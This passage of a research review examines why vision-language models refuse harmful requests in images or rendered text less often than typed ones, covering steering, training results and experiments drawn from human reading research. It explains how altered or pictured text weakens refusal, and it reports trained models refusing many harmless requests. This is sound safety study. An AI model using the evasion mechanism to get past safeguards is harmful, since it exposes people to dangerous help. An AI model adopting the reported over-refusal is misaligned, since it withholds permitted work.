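*Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini, 2026) used typed requests to find the direction in models' internal activity that separates refusals from ordinary answers. Strengthening activity along this direction while the models captioned pictures made them refuse harmful pictures more often than harmless ones, which suggests that they don't handle visual harm entirely separately from harm in text.

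At first the method made models refuse many harmless pictures too, because images of all kinds produced activity along the text-derived direction. The researchers corrected for this by measuring the average activity for plain images in random colours and subtracting it. They also strengthened the direction only when the remaining activity pointed towards refusal. These are the shares of pictures that each model refused before and after this treatment, in percent:

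| Model | Harmful pictures | Harmless pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 18.2, 43.3 | 0.1, 1.3 |
| Molmo2 | 0.2, 68.1 | 0.1, 7.3 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 11.2, 70.4 | 0.5, 10.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.2, 78.5 | 0.1, 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 22.9, 51.1 | 0.1, 0.6 |

Without the correction for plain images, Molmo2 refused 99.2% of the harmless pictures. The method also raised refusals of harmful videos; Qwen3-VL's rate rose from 28.8% to 88.2%. Most models did about as well as before on a test of general knowledge with images, but Qwen3.5's score fell from 50.8% to 38.2%.

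This transfer is compatible with the finding that text and visual safety have different internal structures. Li and colleagues looked for the parts of a model whose removal weakens refusal of pictures and found no compact set. D'Incà and colleagues showed that strengthening a direction learned from text can produce such refusals. A model could recognise visual harm in many ways and still refuse through the same final step that it uses for text. Disabling text units also reduced refusal of harmful pictures, which supports this account.

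The low refusal rates before treatment suggest that harmful pictures often activate this final step too weakly. However, the pictures had no harmful request attached, and the models were writing captions rather than giving instructions, so the results do not show how often the models would help someone cause harm.

A third study, *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models* (Yin, Bodin and colleagues, 2026), measured how much an image's effect on a model's activations overlaps with the direction for refusing text, at three layers in each of five models. The cosine similarity was positive in all 15 cases and averaged 0.35, far above what random directions would give. This overlap is large enough for an image to affect refusal, but only about an eighth of the image's effect, measured by its squared length (0.35²), lies along the refusal direction.

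Yin and colleagues also removed the average effect of an image from the activations, which restored many refusals. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, refusals of harmful requests with images rose from 15.9% to 61.9%, while removing a random direction changed nothing. These figures count only replies that begin with a standard refusal phrase. When another language model judged the replies, the average improvement across all 15 cases was 8 points instead of 41, because the judge counted 81% to 95% of the replies as refusals even without the intervention. Much of the apparent loss of refusal was therefore a change in wording, similar to that in Qwen3.5-9B.

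### Why written guidance helps less with images

A simpler remedy is to add a short written instruction that describes the request as harmful and tells the model to refuse. Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Safe in Its Own Words*. With the instruction, the share of typed requests that LLaVA-CoT answered harmfully fell from 55.6% to 0%, but for requests in images it fell only from 70.1% to 51.5%.

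The model did not have to recognise the harm in this test, because the instruction had already pointed it out. It may not have connected the typed warning with the text in the image, or it may have connected them and answered anyway. LLaVA-CoT also uses its step-by-step reasoning mode only when it is given an image, which complicates the comparison between typed and rendered text.

Two other models showed a smaller gap. With the guidance, R1-OneVision gave harmful answers to 25.3% of typed requests and 39.2% of those in images, and MiMo-VL-7B-RL did so for 2.0% and 21.0%. The researchers used 100 requests per model and do not give matching figures without the guidance, so these results do not show how much it helped. They also tried five other instructions, including one to treat text in an image exactly as if the user had typed it. Even with the most effective instruction for each model,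 LLaVA-CoT gave harmful answers to 25.2% of the requests in images and R1-OneVision to 22.9%.

### Training models to refuse harmful images

Yousaf and colleagues therefore propose training a model on refusals that it writes itself in three steps. After a brief safety warning, the model reasons about a harmful example. It then rewrites its reasoning to explain why the request is harmful, and uses the revised reasoning to write a refusal. The researchers train the model on the reasoning and the refusal together, and on its ordinary answers to harmless examples.

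They compared this method with training on reasoning that a stronger model had written for the same examples. The first column below gives the average percentage of harmful answers on two sets of harmful requests, one of which consists of requests in images. The second gives the average percentage of unnecessary refusals on two harmless sets.

| Model and training | Harmful answers | Unnecessary refusals |
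|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT, untrained | 58.1 | 30.7 |
| LLaVA-CoT, stronger model's reasoning | 2.8 | 71.7 |
| LLaVA-CoT, its own reasoning | 1.7 | 55.9 |
| R1-OneVision, untrained | 60.3 | 33.4 |
| R1-OneVision, stronger model's reasoning | 1.3 | 69.5 |
| R1-OneVision, its own reasoning | 2.6 | 58.7 |

Both kinds of training almost eliminated harmful answers on these tests, but they also made the models refuse harmless material far more often. Training on a model's own reasoning reduced this side effect without removing it. LLaVA-CoT did especially badly on pictures that show something dangerous together with a sign forbidding it, where its rate of unnecessary refusals rose from 17.0% to 71.8%.

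The term "unnecessary refusals" is slightly misleading. For one of the two harmless sets, the researchers asked the model whether the material was safe and counted "no" as a refusal, so that part of the score measures the model's judgement of safety rather than how it responds to ordinary questions.

The benefits also carried over only partly to other material. On another collection of harmful images, LLaVA-CoT's rate of harmful answers fell from 61.8% to 30.0%, which is still high. The researchers did not test the method against people who adapt their requests to it.

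A model can learn to write about the danger in a request without learning to decline it. When the training examples included guidance on reasoning but not on the final answer, LLaVA-CoT still gave harmful answers 29.9% of the time.

*Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026) compares safety training with images, with text and with a mixture of the two. Training with images worked best in every model, producing a rate of harmful answers 4 to 7 points lower than the mixture did. The paper attributes this to text training leaving the visual part of the model unchanged, and concludes that safety learned in one modality does not transfer to another. The results support using images in safety training, but the conclusion about transfer is too strong, because directions learned only from text helped five models refuse harmful pictures.

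A more direct remedy for rendered text would be to adapt the self-distillation that Sun and colleagues used to improve accuracy on questions shown as images. A model would learn to give a rendered request the same refusal it already gives the typed version. Their experiments addressed shortened reasoning, not refusal.

Such training should also include harmless requests in rendered form, or a model might learn to refuse any image that contains text. Yousaf and colleagues tested for this by showing LLaVA-CoT images of harmless but dangerous-sounding questions, written on a white background, and asking whether each was safe. The untrained model wrongly called 25.2% of them unsafe. That rate rose to 34.6% when the model was trained on its own reasoning, and to 52.8% when it was trained on the stronger model's reasoning instead.

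## Hypotheses about refusal that human reading suggests

A model might refuse a typed request but answer the same request in another form for at least four reasons. It may not have read the altered text. It may have read the text but represented it too differently from plain text to trigger a refusal. It may have worked on reading the text instead of considering whether to answer. Or its safety training may not have included that form. Research on human reading suggests how to test each explanation and what result would refute it.

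More than one of these four explanations may be true of the same model, and others are possible. An image can also change what a typed request seems to be about. In the ten-model comparison, Li and colleagues found that when a picture led Qwen2.5-VL-7B to comply with a request it had otherwise refused, about half of its replies mentioned the picture first.

### Text that the model has not read

People have to identify the letters of a faint word separately, so they can make out most of a sentence and still miss the one word that makes it harmful. If models refuse altered requests less often than typed ones because they miss such words, the difference in refusal rates should disappear among requests that a model transcribes correctly. If the difference is just as large among those requests, misreading is not the cause.

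The score should depend on the words that make a request harmful. Sun and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.16 across models and tests) between the share of words that models transcribed wrongly and their accuracy on the questions. They suggest that errors in a few important words may matter more than the overall error rate. Researchers should also compare each altered request with its typed version, because the requests a model can read may be shorter or more explicit than the rest.

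A correct transcript shows that a model can read a text when asked to, but not that it read the text while answering the request. GPT-4o, for example, noticed far more of the large words made of small letters when the prompt directed it to them. If a gap in refusal rates remains among correctly transcribed requests, a linear probe could test whether the model's activations represented the harmful word while it was answering.

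### Text that the model represents too differently

People can often read text that does not quickly activate the words it contains. In *Priming effects in reading words with vertically and horizontally mirrored letters*, Pittrich and Schroeder (2023) used masked primes with each letter flipped either left to right or top to bottom. In lexical decision, only the primes with letters flipped left to right sped up responses to words. When people judged whether two strings were the same, both kinds of prime helped. People can learn to read letters flipped top to bottom quite fluently, so these primes probably failed in lexical decision because they activated the word too weakly in the time available.

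In a model, an altered request might likewise become more similar to the typed version from layer to layer, but not similar enough to trigger refusal before the reply begins. Researchers could test this with the layer-by-layer similarity that Wei, Gao and colleagues calculated for scrambled words, adjusted for the similarity between unrelated requests:

closeness = cos(altered request, its typed version) − average cos(altered request, other typed requests)

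Among requests that the model transcribes correctly, refusals should be more common for those with greater closeness. The explanation would be false if closeness did not predict refusal at any layer.

Models refuse nearly all plainly harmful requests presented in some forms, which leaves little variation to predict. It would help to use a measure that Li and colleagues used to find safety neurons, which adds up the probabilities that a model gives to the first tokens of 17 stock refusals. The measure can distinguish a request that the model is 60% likely to start refusing from one where the likelihood is 95%, even if the model refuses both when tested once. It is less suitable for models that reason before answering, and it misses refusals with unusual openings.

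Much of the difference between a model's representations of pictured and typed text may be unrelated to harm. Researchers should therefore measure how close the two representations are along the direction that separates refusals from ordinary answers, as well as overall.

### Why refusal may be weakest at intermediate legibility

Text becomes harder to read before it becomes unreadable. *Reading vertically and horizontally mirrored text* (Pittrich and Schroeder, 2022) cites an experiment in which people read normal text at 220 words a minute, text with each letter flipped left to right at about 100, and text with each letter flipped top to bottom at about 50.

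If both of the explanations above are true, a model should give the most harmful answers somewhere in this middle range. Let r be the share of harmful requests that the model reads and c the share of those that it refuses. If a model can give useful help only with a request it has read, and helps whenever it does not refuse, then

share answered harmfully = r · (1 − c)

As text becomes less legible, r falls, which reduces harmful answers. If the text's representation also moves away from that of plain text, c falls as well, which increases them. These invented percentages show the result:

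| Legibility | Read (r) | Refused if read (c) | Answered harmfully |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 100 | 95 | 5.0 |
| Good | 95 | 88 | 11.4 |
| Intermediate | 70 | 70 | 21.0 |
| Poor | 30 | 50 | 15.0 |
| Almost illegible | 2 | 40 | 1.2 |

If misreading were the only problem, c would stay at 95% and harmful answers would fall from 5% to 0.1%. If the model read everything but represented it less and less like plain text, harmful answers would rise from 5% to 60%. Harmful answers peak in the middle only when both effects are present.

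Researchers need to count harmful answers directly, because the refusal rate alone would not show this peak. If a model cannot read a picture, it may reply that the picture is unreadable, and that reply is neither a refusal on grounds of harm nor a harmful answer.

In *One Perturbation, Two Failure Modes*, Balakrishnan and Mendapara (2026) found that four models complied more often with harmful requests in images when the images' representations were closer to those of the typed text. Closeness usually rises with legibility, and a model cannot carry out a request it cannot read. The result therefore does not necessarily contradict the prediction that closeness strengthens refusal, which applies only to requests that the model has read. To test that prediction, researchers have to score the model's transcription of each request.

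### Reading that displaces deliberation

Difficulty recognizing letters can affect how people process whole words. Pittrich and Schroeder tracked the eye movements of 30 German speakers as they read sentences with normal and flipped letters. People usually spend longer on rare words than on common ones. Flipping the letters increased this difference in later measures, such as the total time spent on a word, especially when the letters were flipped top to bottom. In the 2011 experiment by Gao, Stine-Morrow and colleagues, people who read through visual noise recalled fewer of the main points.

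Other evidence suggests that difficult reading can improve memory. According to *Memorial consequences of automatized encoding*, eight students remembered inverted sentences for a long time when they had no practice at reading inverted text, but less well once they had become skilled at it. Unpractised readers may have spent longer on each sentence, or remembered how they worked out its shapes rather than what it meant.

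If models deliberate less about a request because they are busy reading it, transcribing the request first should restore refusal, as it restored accuracy on some pictured arithmetic problems. The explanation would be false if refusal stayed low after a correct transcription. A rise in refusal would be harder to interpret, because the transcript is ordinary typed text and should also increase refusal in a model that represents pictured text too differently from typed text, or that never learned to refuse pictured requests.

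A better test would train a model to deliberate about pictures without showing it any harmful requests. Sun and colleagues trained InternVL3-8B to write out its reasoning for arithmetic problems shown as pictures, and its accuracy on pictured general-knowledge questions rose from 33.9% to 68.0%. If a lack of deliberation weakens refusal, similar training should make models refuse more harmful requests in pictures. If a model started writing out its reasoning about these requests but didn't refuse more of them, a lack of deliberation would be an unlikely cause of the weaker refusal.

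But more reasoning does not always lead to more refusal. In the ten-model comparison, the reasoning version of Qwen3.5-9B refused fewer rendered requests under the neutral instruction than the ordinary version.

### Forms missing from safety training

If mismatched generalization is the cause, adding the missing form to safety training should strengthen refusal in that form. It is less obvious whether this would also help with other forms, but studies of people learning to read distorted print suggest what to expect.

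People learn to read distorted print quickly. In *Memorial consequences of automatized encoding*, 12 students read up to 160 pages of inverted text, and their speed approached that for normal text. The logarithm of their reading time fell in a straight line as the logarithm of practice increased. If T is the time per page after N pages, this means that

T = A · N^(−b)

Here A is the time taken to read the first page and b is the rate of learning. If b were 0.3, a value chosen for illustration, each doubling of practice would reduce reading time by about 19%.

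Some of this learning is specific to particular texts. In *Reading a year later* (Kolers, 1976), six students returned 13 to 15 months after learning to read inverted text. They read new pages more slowly than pages they had seen before.

Practice with transformed words can also help people read new ones. In *Identification of typographically transformed words* (1986), it helped only when the new words shared letters with the practised words in the same case. Practice with a transformed *a*, for example, did not help with a transformed *A*. The benefit also depended on the patterns that neighbouring letters formed and on the shape of the word. This suggests that people had learned particular shapes rather than a general skill for reading odd-looking text.

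Other experiments have found broader transfer. In *Training peripheral vision to read*, 14 people trained with letters 2.5 degrees high, and all of them also read at least 45% faster with letters 1 degree high. The best evidence that transfer depends on the degree of similarity comes from objects rather than print. *Mental rotation and orientation dependence in shape recognition* reports that after people practised recognising shapes at certain angles, they took longer to recognise them at new angles that were further from the practised ones.

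Known words help people learn new letter shapes. Norris, Butterfield and colleagues (2006), in *Lexically guided retuning of letter perception*, made a character halfway between N and H. One group saw it in 60 words that required an N, such as REIGN, and another in 60 words that required an H, such as WEIGH. When they later classified single characters ranging from N to H, the first group answered "N" more often, by 29 percentage points at the start and 17 by the end. Two further groups saw the character only in nonwords, and their answers did not reliably differ.

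Each group had only 12 people. In a second version of the experiment, with twice as many people and slight changes to most of the other letters, the difference was 15 points, which was statistically significant but not significantly larger than the difference between the groups that saw nonwords.

For models, these results suggest that safety training on an altered form of text will work only if the model can recognise the requests written in it. Training on examples it can't read might teach it to refuse anything unusual, much as training on altered Chinese text led GPT-4o-mini to flag many harmless sentences.

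The variety of the training examples may matter too. *The Effect of Stimulus Variability on Learning and Generalization of Reading* taught 60 adults an artificial script. Those who practised 24 words did better than those who practised 12 words twice as often, both on the practised words and on new words written in the same characters. For a fixed number of training examples, training on many different harmful requests should therefore work better than repeating a few. The experiment did not vary the shapes of the letters, so it is weaker evidence about training on many forms.

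*Catching a captcha* provides some evidence for its conclusion that exposure to varied letter shapes makes readers more resistant to distortion, even without explicit training. After training, priming increased both in a new script that people had learned and in a control script that they had only seen. The training did not change the transposed-letter effect, so the benefit did not extend to every aspect of reading.

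To test for graded transfer in models, researchers could train copies of a model to refuse harmful requests in one form each and then test every copy on all the forms:

gain in form j after training on form i = a + b · similarity(i, j)

Researchers should measure the gain by how well the model separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so that refusing everything more often does not count. If missing training explains the poor refusal, refusal should improve in the trained form. If it does not improve even though the model can read that form, missing training is an unlikely explanation. If transfer works as it does in people, b should be positive. A value near zero would refute graded transfer.

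The 1986 experiment suggests that a model trained to refuse requests in flipped lower-case letters should improve more on new requests in flipped lower case than on those in flipped capitals. If it improves equally on both, it has learned something more general than the people in the experiment did.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

One experiment could test all four explanations with 300 harmful requests and 300 harmless ones matched in topic, length and wording. Researchers would present each request as typed text with a blank image, to control for the effect of adding an image, and as an image of printed text at five levels of visual noise.

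People would transcribe only the harmless requests, to avoid exposing them to harmful material, and would do so from a fixed distance and with a time limit. Their scores would show how legible the text is to people at each noise level. The model would transcribe every picture in a separate run. Researchers would count a request as read only if the model correctly transcribed every word that determines its meaning. They would sort the model's replies to the harmful requests into refusals, harmful answers, reports that the text is unreadable, and other replies.

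The results in the rest of this example are invented. The model refuses 95% of the typed harmful requests. At the middle noise level, it reads 210 of the 300 pictures and refuses 147 of those, or 70%. If misreading were the only problem, it would refuse about 95% of the requests it read, so at least one other explanation must apply.

To find out which, researchers would train four copies of the model:

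- **Representation:** the first copy learns to represent harmless noisy text more like typed text.
- **Working:** the second learns to write out its working for harmless problems in noisy print.
- **Similar form:** the third learns to refuse harmful requests in blurred print, which earlier measurements have shown to be similar to noisy print for this model.
- **Different form:** the fourth learns to refuse the same requests with the letters flipped top to bottom.

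The last two copies would also learn to answer harmless requests in the same print. The table shows how many of the 210 requests each copy might refuse, in percent, if only one explanation were true:

| Model | Text not read | Represented too differently | Too little deliberation | Missing from training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95 | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| Representation | 95 | 92 | 72 | 71 |
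| Working | 95 | 71 | 91 | 72 |
| Similar form | 95 | 80 | 80 | 90 |
| Different form | 95 | 80 | 80 | 74 |

The 80% figures allow for the possibility that any refusal training makes a model more cautious. With 210 requests, the margin of error for a rate of 70% is about 6 percentage points, so the experiment could detect a rise to 91% but not to 72%. Researchers should also measure both closeness and the length of written reasoning after each kind of training, because training meant to change one might also change the other.

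The refusal rate for harmless requests would show whether the model has become worse at recognising harm or just less willing to refuse. Suppose the model refuses 95% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones when they are typed. The separation is then 2.93 on the scale that Zhang, Feng and colleagues used. If the model refuses 70% of harmful requests and still 10% of harmless ones in noisy print, the separation falls to 1.81, so it has become much worse at telling them apart. If it refuses 70% of harmful requests but only 1% of harmless ones, the separation is 2.85, so it can tell them apart almost as well as before but is less willing to refuse either kind.

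The five noise levels also test the prediction about intermediate legibility. People will probably read some pictures that the model cannot, because image networks seem to be sensitive to a wider range of noise. Harmful answers should therefore peak where the model's transcription begins to fail, even if people still read that print easily. If harmful answers peaked at the same noise level in models with very different reading scores, legibility to the model could not explain the peak.

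### Where the comparison with people does not help

People have no counterpart to tokens. Experiments on how people read flipped or noisy letters can suggest predictions about pictures of text, but they cannot explain why a typed misspelling splits a word into unfamiliar pieces. For typed text, a lack of training is easier to test for by counting how often a form occurs in the training data than by measuring how well people read it.

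People also have no trained refusal like a model's. The reading experiments measured speed, accuracy and memory, so they provide no human refusal rate to compare with a model's. In CamHarmTI, people judged whether posts were harmful but did not have to decide whether to help anyone.

Milliseconds do not correspond to layers either. Researchers can at most check whether the forms that prime people more strongly also come closer to plain text inside a model. Even the order of forms in people depends on the task, since letters flipped top to bottom helped people match strings but did not help them recognise words.

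We also can't convert a hundred pages of practice into a number of training examples. More importantly, people in the practice experiments were learning to read an unfamiliar form, while a model with a gap in its safety training can already read the form and has to learn how to respond to it. Graded transfer in human reading is therefore a reason to test for graded transfer in refusal, but weak evidence that models will show it.
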